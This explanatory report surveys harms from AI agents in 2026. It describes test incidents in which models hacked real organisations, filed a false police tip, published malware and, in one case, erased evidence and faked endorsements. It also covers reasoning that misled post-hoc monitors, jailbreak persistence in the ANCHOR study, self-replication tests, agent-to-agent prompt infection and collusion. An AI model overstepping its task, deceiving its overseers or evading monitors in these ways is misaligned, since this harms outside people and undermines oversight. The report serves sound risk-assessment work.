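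AISI found similar behaviour in its own tests, where 10 of 122 runs of cyber challenges with several models included a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The Record, a cybersecurity news service, reports that one agent put malware on GitHub. When a user pointed this out in public, the agent rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence and arranged fake endorsements. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

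Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that two outside testers, one of them AISI, disclosed new cases on August 4. Some of the hacking attempts succeeded.

Anthropic disclosed the false police tip on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report covers milder behaviour on real websites, some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Besides submitting the tip, Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

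In the cases that Anthropic and AISI found in their own tests, the time to detection ranged from days to about seven months.

| Incident | Happened | Found | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | Break-ins at outside organisations |
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and the research model | April 2026 or later | July 24, 2026 | Break-ins at three organisations, deleted records, malicious code run on 15 systems |
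| False police tip | July 18, 2026 | September 28, 2026 | One false report |
| AISI's cyber tests | July 25–28, 2026 | Within days | None known |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date on which Anthropic found the tip. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up, but the department called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". A more believable tip could have wasted investigators' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person long before anyone at Anthropic read the log.

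Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate depends heavily on how often somebody left an internet connection open by mistake, because most of Anthropic's test environments had no connection. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. In its tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about one in five, nearly 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's runs.

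Neither figure would be a sound value of *p* for the office-agent case, because the testers had told the models to attack something and had switched off their cyber safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The October cases are closer to office work, since some involved everyday tasks on websites, but Anthropic did not publish how many incidents there were or in what share of runs they occurred (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

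### Honest error, recklessness and unintended goals

An agent makes an honest error when it acts on false information and its action would have been acceptable if the information had been true. It pursues an unintended goal when it works towards something other than its task. Anthropic calls this agentic misalignment and gives examples such as protecting another model or steering a human co-worker against the user's instructions. Better information should correct an honest error, but it could make an agent with an unintended goal more effective at pursuing that goal.

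Neither the harmful action alone nor the model's own account can establish which of them occurred. Anthropic at first described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. In September it withdrew that interpretation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

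In the later investigation, Anthropic restarted the models from points partway through the logs, changed the evidence they saw and observed whether they still attacked. An agent that had made an honest error should stop once it has the correct facts.

Opus 4.7 came fairly close to this. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The research prototype's decision to stop was partly luck, because it continued in most reruns.

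Mythos 5's behaviour was the most worrying. During the incident, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. In the reruns, stronger signs that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier steps were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

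Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. The incidents therefore fall between honest error and pursuit of an unintended goal, because the models kept to their assigned task but gave too little weight to the harm it might cause.

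The AISI incident is harder to classify. An agent that erases evidence and invents supporters is being deceptive, but it may be doing so only to complete an attack it was told to carry out. Such deception does not prove that the agent had another goal, but it makes the agent harder to supervise in either case.

Biased reasoning can also mislead the monitors meant to catch it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which block actions before they take effect, reliably caught these behaviours. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that ends the task and alerts a person when it detects an attempt to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access.

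### How far agents exceed their tasks

Incidents show the worst cases that somebody found. Researchers have to give many agents the same tasks and compare the results to learn how often agents do more than a user asked. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) did this with command-line agents, which operate a computer through typed commands. The users in the study were malicious, so much of it concerns deliberate misuse, but it also measured what the agents did beyond their instructions.

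Song and Qi drew the tasks from 5,770 US judicial opinions in criminal cases. They kept the cases in which a computer would have helped the offender and used a language model to rewrite the crimes as neutral instructions. Three models, including the one that rewrote the crimes, then voted on whether each instruction still described the same illegal acts, which left 836 tasks. Song and Qi used 300 for single requests and 30 for longer conversations. In the conversations, an AI model trained on examples of manipulative behaviour played a user who rephrased requests and broke them into parts whenever the agent refused. For safety, a language model simulated the agents' email, databases and other applications.

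Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every direct request, GPT-5.2 refused 62% and Gemini 3 Flash refused 5%. In the longer conversations, none of the eight models tested kept refusing when the simulated user persisted. The user needed an average of about 20 turns with Haiku and four or five with the open-weight models.

To measure how far an agent exceeded its task, an automated grader gave each run in which the agent complied an "execution autonomy" score from 0 to 100. One case served as a fixed reference at 50. The user had asked for a secure money transfer, and the agent built a complete cryptocurrency payment system instead of using an existing service. Song and Qi report the share of runs that scored above 60 for these models:

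| Model | Runs scoring above 60 |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 51% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9% |

Within the Qwen family, the larger models went beyond their tasks more often. GLM-4.5 and MiMo-v2-Flash, which their developers designed for use as agents, did so more than the general-purpose Qwen3-235B. Haiku's average score rose from 29.6 to 55.2 when the researchers added realistic work files and company applications to the test environment. A test in a bare environment may therefore underestimate how far an agent will go beyond its task in a real office.

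The scores do not measure how much of the extra work was harmful. The grader was told to assess how far the agent "went the extra mile", so both harmless and dangerous extra work could raise the score. The task description in the grader's instructions also included a request to start with a comprehensive plan, which could have encouraged agents to do more.

A second measure, the catastrophic risk score, rated the damage that the agent's work could do. Song and Qi told the grader to assume that somebody had successfully deployed that work and kept it running, so the score estimates *h* given success and does not estimate *p*. Its scale is unclear. The grader's instructions placed losses of hundreds of millions of dollars at 100, while the paper's introduction associates scores of 40–55 with losses of hundreds of millions to billions.

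The grader was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It classified two GPT-5.2 runs as refusals because the agent had described harmful products in the language of safety, and the researchers found the mistake only by reading the runs. They checked a sample of the tasks by hand but describe no similar check of the harm scores. An automated grader can read thousands of pages of logs consistently, which makes it useful for comparing agents under the same conditions. Its scores do not forecast losses, and adding them across deployments would not give total harm.

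### Self-replication and the acquisition of resources

An operator can normally stop an uninstructed action by shutting the agent down. That would be much harder if the agent could copy itself to other computers and pay to keep the copies running. A test showing that an agent can copy itself or acquire money or computing power does not show that it would tend to do so.

AISI's RepliBench (2025) divided self-replication into four parts: acquiring resources, obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), starting a copy on another computer, and keeping that copy running. Models from early 2025 completed many of the separate tasks but had difficulty with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. By the end of 2025, it had recorded much higher success rates on such tasks,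 though still in simplified environments.

Song and Qi cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which 11 of 32 AI systems replicated themselves. But those systems started with their own files on the machine and did not have to find money or a new computer. The results show that many systems can start a copy of themselves, which is only one of the four parts of RepliBench.

The tests also leave out most of the obstacles that a copy would face. Cloud providers close suspicious accounts, and banks freeze payments. A large model needs expensive hardware, which somebody has to keep paying for. Once people know about an unauthorised copy, they can search for it. Anyone can already download the weights of an open-weight model, so the remaining obstacles for those models are mostly money and detection. The activist who ran a hacking campaign for a month on stolen access keys showed that a person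 can avoid paying for a while.

The PyPI incident is a small piece of evidence from the real internet. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an account and tried several ways to get money for one, including cryptocurrency. Anthropic reports that all these attempts failed and that none of the models in its three incidents copied itself out of the test environment. The model looked for money because its task seemed to require it, and there was no sign that it was aiming to survive or grow. An assessor who looks for resource acquisition only in agents with their own long-term plans would miss cases like this.

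### Early warnings or ordinary faults

Researchers and commentators disagree about whether the incidents of 2026 foreshadow loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system. Some attribute the incidents to ordinary faults in test software. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the model acted on false information its prompt gave about its surroundings, and that the cause was "not a model deciding to break out". Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to advertise the models' power. It also lists weaknesses that AISI identified in its own tests, where staff had disabled some safeguards and had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet.

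AISI nevertheless said, in a statement quoted by The Record, that the incidents point to "a shift in the risk landscape", because capable agents with privileged access can now cause harm without anyone deliberately misusing them. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* reports that AISI had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

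An ordinary fault is a more plausible explanation for Anthropic's four incidents than for the others. Anthropic believes that none would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But a configuration error can't explain the AISI incident, because AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. Some of the milder cases in Anthropic's October report also came from tests with intentional access. In OpenAI's case, the models got out by exploiting a flaw. Better isolation would make such incidents rarer in laboratories, but an office can't isolate agents that need email and the web to do their work.

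The evidence for loss of control is also incomplete. Nobody has reported that an agent in these incidents kept operating after its operators tried to stop it, and AISI contained its agents in about an hour. The incidents do establish a tendency to continue despite signs of harm, and that tendency can vary between models. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated. This time it was, so the test doesn't measure how often they would mistake the real internet for a simulation.

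## Harm from many small actions and from shared failures

Each incident of 2026 involved an identifiable action that should not have happened, such as the false police tip or the malicious package. Harm can also build up from deployments that nobody would object to individually. Agents can overload an institution that many people depend on, make the same mistake in thousands of places because they run on similar models, or pass errors to one another. Over years, people who leave more and more decisions to agents may also lose influence over the institutions meant to serve them. Researchers have found dozens of probable cases of overload, but the loss of influence is still mainly a theoretical argument.

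### Overload of shared institutions

In the filing case, the public office can process 11,000 submissions a week and used to receive 10,000. Agents now add 2,000 a week, all of them valid, so 12,000 arrive and the backlog grows by 1,000 a week. After a year, 52,000 submissions are waiting, and a person who files then waits nearly five weeks before anyone looks at the case.

The office finishes a submission about every 55 seconds, counting nights and weekends. Until the queue clears, an extra submission delays each person who files after it by less than a minute. With 12,000 people filing each week, that adds about 183 hours of waiting per week, which the person who sent the extra submission doesn't notice.

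If the agents had added only 1,000 submissions a week, they would have used up the office's spare capacity without creating a lasting backlog. An assessor who studied the office then could have concluded that the agents did no harm, and badly underestimated the effect of doubling their number.

Catching up takes a long time. If every agent stopped after a year, the office could clear 1,000 old submissions a week and would need another year to finish. If the agents carried on and the office raised its capacity by 10%, to 12,100 a week, the backlog would shrink by 100 a week and take another ten years to clear. Agents can also create a backlog by making submissions longer. If each one took 20% more time to process, the office could handle only about 9,200 a week, fewer than the 10,000 it received before agents arrived.

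The extra demand is partly a benefit, because some of the 2,000 people had a good claim all along but used to give up on the forms. An assessor should count their gain as well as the waiting time.

Government services have started to report surges of this kind. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, searched for them in 12 countries, starting from 2,288 candidate services. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier to submit, demand had changed accordingly, and a public body or another reputable source attributed the change to AI. That left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions, and in 58 of those cases government officials had pointed to AI.

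Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-written claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. People contest more refusals because doing so has become easy, but there is no evidence that they win more often. A wave of AI-generated freedom of information requests led the Australian government to consider bringing back fees. In Japan, authorities blocked submissions from certain internet addresses during a consultation on the national energy plan.

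Most of these cases involve less autonomy than the filing case. In 87% of them, AI systems produced legally sophisticated text cheaply, and people usually handled the rest themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign of agents navigating government websites on their own. The manual steps still limit the surges, which could grow if agents take over those steps.

The study can't establish how much of any surge AI caused, and some volumes were already rising before ChatGPT came out in 2022. The sample also over-represents free-form writing, because a clerk may recognise machine-written prose but can't tell whether an agent ticked the boxes on a form. The true number of cases could therefore be higher. The risk is probably greatest for courts and tax offices, where a successful submission is worth a lot of money and the effort of preparing one used to keep demand low.

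So far the strain has been moderate. Staff are overworked and agencies have asked for more money, but past mass comment campaigns caused more disruption. Schmitz and colleagues expect measures such as fees, identity checks and limits per person to stop most floods, because such measures have worked before and governments can introduce many of them quickly. But these measures discourage poor people and those with weak digital skills the most. The harm would then shift to people who never join the queue, while the office's statistics improved.

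### The same mistake in many places

Overload can occur even if every agent works perfectly, but algorithmic monoculture causes harm when many agents make the same mistake. People usually worry about a sudden shock. For example, a faulty update could make office agents at thousands of firms delete records in the same week, and there would be too few specialists to help every firm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even without a shock. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both firms. The algorithm is more accurate than the evaluators, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking, with the same errors. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate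 who is still available.

If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires later gets the second name on the same list, whereas an evaluator would have given it a fresh opinion. Under common assumptions about ranking errors, the first choice of a fresh ranking is better on average than the second choice of an old, equally accurate one. A hiring committee that needs two people would therefore do better to meet again the next day to choose the second than to take the top two names from one meeting.

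Greater accuracy works in the other direction, so a much better algorithm is worth sharing. The problem arises when the algorithm is only somewhat better. Suppose that its accuracy is at the level where a firm whose competitor uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or with an evaluator. The argument then takes three steps:

1. When both firms use the algorithm, each does as well on average as it would by switching to an evaluator alone.
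2. A firm with an evaluator does better if its competitor has one too, because a less accurate competitor is less likely to take the best candidate.
3. Both firms would therefore do better if both used evaluators.

If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm will prefer it whatever the other does, but both will make worse hires than if neither had used it. A test at one firm would show only an improvement.

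This result establishes that a loss is possible, but not that it is large. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) extended the model to any number of firms and sources of advice. (Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) They proved that when each firm chooses its own source, the total value of the people hired is at least half the best achievable. They call this reassuring, but losing nearly half the possible value would still be a serious problem. The guarantee also assumes that each source is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. Systematic bias weakens the guarantee, and without any assumption of this kind there is no guarantee. The total also counts only the value to employers, so it leaves out the loss to an applicant whom every firm rejects for the same bad reason.

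A market with several AI developers would be safer if their models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using the answers of more than 350 models. It found that two models were more likely to share errors if they came from the same company or if both were highly accurate. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often all 67 models in a newer group, from 21 providers, failed the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

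| Test | Shared errors | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, 349 models | Two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time | 13% if they had guessed at random |
| Easier multiple-choice questions, 71 models | Same wrong answer 60% of the time | 33% if they had guessed at random |
| 330 mathematics problems, 67 models | Every model failed on 5.2% of problems | 2.3% predicted from how often pairs of models failed together |
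| 568 forecasting questions, three models | Errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 | 0 if the errors had been unrelated |

Chen's result matters to a firm that has one model check another's work. If every model is wrong, no way of combining their answers will select a correct one, and studying models in pairs would underestimate how often this happens. But the 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, and a few mistakes in the answer key would raise it just as a shared fault in the models would.

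Shared errors may also occur because some questions are hard, just as two students can both fail the hardest question in an exam without copying from each other. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the multiple-choice data, allowing for the difficulty of each question, and the apparent excess agreement shrank sharply or even reversed. This weakens some of the evidence for the original argument about monoculture, which Raghavan co-wrote.

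But the analysis had to rely on the models' own answers to estimate difficulty, so a fault shared by all the models could look like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, the agreement seemed to be little more than noise. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. They concluded that they could not tell from the data which explanation was right.

Either explanation can produce the same loss. If agents at a thousand firms misread an unusual invoice because it is confusing, all thousand firms still pay the wrong amount. Difficulty matters more when estimating the baseline, which is the loss that would have occurred without the agents. Human clerks might have misread the invoice too, in which case the agents have added little harm.

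Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms used language models to rank applicants for the same job. Each firm interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. That comparison exaggerates the effect of monoculture, because some applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

Shared errors are therefore well documented in tests, but these studies did not observe many deployed systems failing together. Simultaneous failure across an economy is still an inference from similar answers.

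### Cascades and collusion between agents

Agents can also cause harm by interacting with one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways this can happen. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal act in incompatible ways. In conflict, agents with different goals leave everyone worse off than necessary. In collusion, agents cooperate where the public needs them to compete.

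In one experiment, two models had to let an emergency vehicle pass. One had learned the American rule of moving to the right, and the other had learned to move to the left. Either rule would have worked if both models had learned it. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

Small errors can also accumulate as information passes through a chain of agents. Hammond and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly and tested after each round whether another copy of the model could still answer factual questions about them. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of about 6% of the remaining accuracy per round. A company that checked only one rewrite might accept a loss of that size. The experiment used GPT-3.5, a much older model, and some instructions asked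 for changes such as a humorous tone, so office agents today would probably lose less.

An attacker can exploit the same connections. In a prompt infection, hidden instructions in a message or web page cause an agent to pass them on to other agents. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation by Gu and colleagues in which one manipulated image could compromise a network of up to a million agents. Such an attack spreads quickly because each compromised agent can compromise others. If the number of compromised agents doubled every round, it would grow from one to a million in about 20 rounds.

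The danger is harder to control when the agents belong to different organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, compares systems run by one organisation, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet. A single organisation can inspect every message and shut everything down. When an infection crosses between organisations, each may see only something slightly odd, such as an unexpected request, and nobody sees the whole chain.

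Attempts at such attacks are already common on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A study that Reid and colleagues cite found 506 attempts there in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents. One participant made 60 duplicate posts. The count of attempts does not show how many agents obeyed or how far the instructions spread.

There is better evidence of collusion from a real market, although it involves simpler software. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted automatic pricing software. Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues which found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Reid and colleagues cite the same research for a rise of roughly 36% in markets with two or three stations. Both reports treat the result as evidence of collusion.

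Such programs can keep prices high without communicating. Both stations earn less if one program cuts its price and the other follows, but more if the other follows an increase. After enough rounds, each program may learn to stop undercutting its competitor. The stations gain at their customers' expense, so a station that assessed only its own deployment would find a benefit. Measuring the full cost requires adding up the customers' losses across the whole market.

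These programs were not language models, and Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most research on AI collusion is speculative or confined to simple settings. In simulations, language models have also set prices above the competitive level and exhausted shared resources. Piatti and colleagues gave groups of models neutral instructions and a renewable resource, such as a fishery. Reid and colleagues report that the models quickly used up the resource in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. In the filing case, the public office's staff time is a similar shared resource, and no user gains by telling an agent to limit its filings.

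Programs can also interact too fast for people to intervene. On May 6, 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes while high-frequency trading programs reacted to the market and to each other. Later studies concluded that the programs made the crash worse but did not cause it. Simple algorithms have already produced rapid feedback and probably colluded in real markets, but the evidence for agents based on language models still comes mostly from experiments.

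### Slow loss of influence and trust

Some harms could develop so gradually that no single year looks alarming. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI, sorts risks by who is responsible and whether they intended the harm. The table gives an example of each of its six types.

| Type of risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular is responsible | Thousands of users overload a public office |
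| The impact is bigger than expected | A research prototype spreads far beyond the laboratory |
| The impact is worse than expected | A popular product meant to help people turns out to harm them |
| Developers are wilfully indifferent | A company knows that its product harms outsiders and keeps selling it |
| Criminals use AI as a weapon | Extortion groups direct an intrusion agent |
| States use AI as a weapon | A government runs an automated attack on another country |

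Diffuse responsibility is the most relevant type here, because there may be no decision that a regulator could reverse. Critch and Russell imagine companies that automate their management and then trade more and more with other automated companies. Each company would lose business by stopping, even if the resulting economy no longer served people well.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI might cause a catastrophe. A decisive risk is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a very powerful AI system. An accumulative risk builds up from many smaller harms, such as manipulation, security failures and economic disruption. These harms weaken institutions until they collapse under a shock they would once have survived. For instance, a public office that already has a year's backlog can't cope with the extra claims after a major flood.

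This happens only if damage accumulates faster than institutions repair it. Schmitz and colleagues provide some evidence that institutions respond, since governments took explicit action in 56% of the cases, and the measures that restricted submissions appeared to work. But those restrictions can make services worse to use, and people's experience of public services strongly predicts their trust in government, so an office could clear its backlog and still lose some of the public's trust.

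*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems can do most of that work more cheaply, people lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed. They may keep their formal rights, but companies and officials have less reason to respect those rights. Losses of influence in one area can also reinforce losses in another, for example if firms that no longer need many workers use their wealth to influence the law.

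People could still defend their interests. They would keep their votes and property unless the law changed, and they could use their own agents to organise, bargain and spot abuses. Kulveit and colleagues also assume that AI will eventually replace people across most of the economy and the state, which has not happened. If human work stays valuable in many fields, people will keep much of the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

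These defences work less well when they require everyone to act together. A company that keeps expensive human managers may lose to one that does not, even if the owners of both would prefer an economy run by people. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues more generally that AI systems can each behave as people intend and still cause harm collectively. This argument makes gradual disempowerment harder to dismiss, but it does not show that it has begun or how fast it would go.

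Evidence would be hard to interpret. People may leave decisions to agents because the agents do the job better, and a person who gladly stops filling in tax forms has lost nothing important. Großmann also points out that widespread use of AI may change the values by which people judge it. Surveys could then show growing satisfaction with automated decisions while people's ability to overturn them declined, so an assessor would need to measure that ability directly.

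## Classifying the capabilities with the NIST generative AI profile

After identifying a harm, an assessor needs to give it a name that other assessors would also choose. If one company records a deleted database as a security failure and another records the same mistake as a user error, nobody can combine their figures. NIST published a list of names assessors can use in its generative AI profile (AI 600-1) in July 2024. The list suits the intrusion case well, but it has no single category for an office agent that exceeds its task, and none at all for a flood of valid submissions.

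### A voluntary guide for individual organisations

The profile is a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, general guidance that NIST released in January 2023 for organisations that design, build or use AI. The framework groups their work into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the setting in which a system will run and what it might affect, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers the response to the test results. A profile applies these functions to a particular industry or technology, in this case generative AI across all industries.

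An executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 required NIST to write the profile, but following it is voluntary. The profile suggests more than 200 actions (Miller, 2024, *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*), and organisations choose among them based on their goals, their resources and how much risk they are willing to accept. The Center for AI Policy argued in *What's Missing from NIST's New Guidance on Generative AI* that many companies may ignore voluntary standards, and it wanted Congress to legislate minimum safety requirements.

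Even a company that follows the profile closely will mostly consider how much risk it can bear itself. In the filing case, the companies whose agents send the submissions do almost none of the extra waiting, so they could tolerate a lot of it.

The profile's origins also limit what it covers. NIST drew on a public working group that focused on governance, testing before release, incident disclosure, and content provenance (records of where a text or image came from). Dozens of the suggested actions therefore concern provenance. Only one mentions autonomous agents. It lists them among security threats such as eavesdropping and model theft, but does not explain what kind of threat they pose.

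### Four dimensions and twelve risks

NIST describes risks along several dimensions, including the stage of the system's lifecycle at which they arise, from design to retirement. Another dimension is the source of the risk, which may be the model's design or training, its inputs or outputs, or people's behaviour. A third is time scale, which distinguishes abrupt harm from harm that builds up slowly, such as a gradual loss of trust in public institutions.

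Scope is how far a risk extends, so it is the most important dimension for estimating total harm. A risk may exist in a single model or system, in one application of it, or at what NIST calls the ecosystem level, beyond any single system or organisation. NIST's examples of ecosystem-level risks include algorithmic monoculture, for which it links to the paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan, and effects on jobs and creative work.

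The profile then lists twelve risks. The last column of this table shows how NIST groups them in a footnote.

| Risk | In plain words | Group |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Misuse |
| Confabulation | False content that a model presents with confidence | Technical |
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Threats, incitement, hate speech, and advice on self-harm or crime | Technical |
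| Data Privacy | Leaks or unauthorised use of personal and other sensitive data | All three |
| Environmental Impacts | Damage from the energy and other resources that models consume | Ecosystem |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Worse results for some groups of people, and outputs that are too much alike | Technical |
| Human-AI Configuration | People who trust a system too much or too little, or become attached to it | Misuse |
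| Information Integrity | Misleading content on a large scale, whether deliberate or not | Misuse |
| Information Security | Easier cyberattacks, and new ways to attack AI systems | Misuse |
| Intellectual Property | Copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets | Ecosystem |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent | Misuse |
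| Value Chain and Component Integration | Outside data, models or software that nobody has checked properly or can trace | Technical |

Most of the list concerns content that a model produces or reveals. NIST took its definition of generative AI from the executive order, which describes models that generate synthetic content such as text, images and video. This described the chatbots of early 2024 reasonably well. But when an agent deletes a file or places an order, the harm comes from the action, and someone who reads only the agent's final message may find nothing wrong.

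The categories also overlap, because NIST named some after the thing at risk and others after the cause. If a faulty plug-in leaks customers' addresses, the leak belongs under both Data Privacy and Value Chain and Component Integration.

### Placing the three cases

The intrusion case is the easiest to classify. The harm arises while the agent is in operation, results from deliberate misuse, and usually comes abruptly, when the criminals copy the files and demand money. The criminals use the agent to find and exploit software flaws automatically, and NIST's definition of Information Security includes the lower barriers to hacking that result. If the stolen files contain personal data, Data Privacy also applies.

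The Information Security category does not record how much of an attack ran without people. In 2024, NIST expected attackers to build "security co-pilots" that would advise them on matters such as avoiding detection. A year later, in the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected, an agent did most of the tactical work. Both uses belong to the same category, but the second allows the same group to attack far more companies. An assessor therefore has to record the degree of autonomy separately.

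The scope of the intrusion case depends on the number of attackers. A single break-in mainly affects one company and its customers. If hundreds of groups use agents to exploit the same flaw before most companies have installed the fix, the risk reaches the ecosystem level, though the category is still Information Security.

The office-agent case is much harder. Take the agent that deletes another department's records while tidying a folder. Several categories apply only under certain conditions:

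- Confabulation applies if the agent also produced false content, for example by reporting that the files were duplicates.
- Human-AI Configuration applies if the employee relied on the agent too much, but a careful employee could have lost the records too.
- Information Security covers damage from cyberattacks, so it would apply if an attacker had planted hidden instructions in one of the files.
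- Value Chain and Component Integration applies if the fault came from an outside model or plug-in that the firm could not inspect.

If none of these conditions holds, the deletion has no category. The incident in which the agent sends a customer an internal document is easier to classify. It belongs under Data Privacy if the document contains personal data, and probably under Intellectual Property if it reveals a trade secret. So two incidents with the same cause, an agent that exceeded its task, can fall into different categories.

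This makes the incidents hard to count. Suppose firms in one city record 1,000 such mistakes in a year. If they file each mistake under the closest category, the mistakes might divide evenly among four categories, and a regulator would see 250 in each and no sign of a common cause. If they instead file each mistake under every category that applies, and two apply on average, the regulator would count 2,000 mistakes.

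Both problems are simple to fix. Firms can choose one main category for counting, based on the immediate harm, and record any others as tags. They can also add their own label for uninstructed actions, so that the regulator can find all 1,000. NIST lets organisations categorise the risks further, so the extra label is compatible with the profile.

No category fits the filing case. Information Integrity does not apply because the submissions are accurate, and Human-AI Configuration does not apply because the users' trust in their agents is justified. Information Security does not apply either. It covers the loss of a system's availability, and the public office has become less available to applicants, but NIST connects that loss to targeted cyberattacks, while these users are exercising a legal right.

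The ecosystem level of scope does fit, because the harm appears only when one adds up submissions from many separate systems. An assessor can therefore record how far the harm extends but not what kind of harm it is, so someone who later searched several agencies' records for similar overloads would have no category to search under.

### Footnote 5 and the ecosystem group

The groups in the table come from the profile's fifth footnote. NIST based them partly on a scientific report on AI safety that the UK government published in 2024. Technical risks come from malfunctions, misuse risks come from how people use a system, and ecosystem risks affect society more widely. NIST also calls the ecosystem group "systemic risks", so an assessor of total harm would naturally start there.

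That group contains only data privacy, environmental impacts and intellectual property. An assessor who added up just these harms would count the electricity that agents use and the copyrighted books they copy, but would leave out a wave of extortion attacks, a fault shared by thousands of office agents, and a year's backlog at a public office.

The footnote also fits poorly with the rest of the profile. The main text gives algorithmic monoculture as an example of an ecosystem-level risk, and a later action on monoculture is tagged Harmful Bias and Homogenization. But the footnote puts that category in the technical group, with the faults of individual models. NIST also gives labour markets as an ecosystem example, but none of the twelve categories covers them. Jessica Newman, who directed the AI Security Initiative at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, told Miller that many groups had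 asked for such a category and that NIST had ignored them.

It is also odd to class Human-AI Configuration as misuse, since an employee who trusts an agent too much isn't misusing it in any ordinary sense. NIST's April 2024 draft defined this category to include abuse and misuse by humans, but NIST later removed those words. The footnote also uses the draft's title for another category, "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations". NIST may therefore have devised the groups for the draft's list and only partly revised them.

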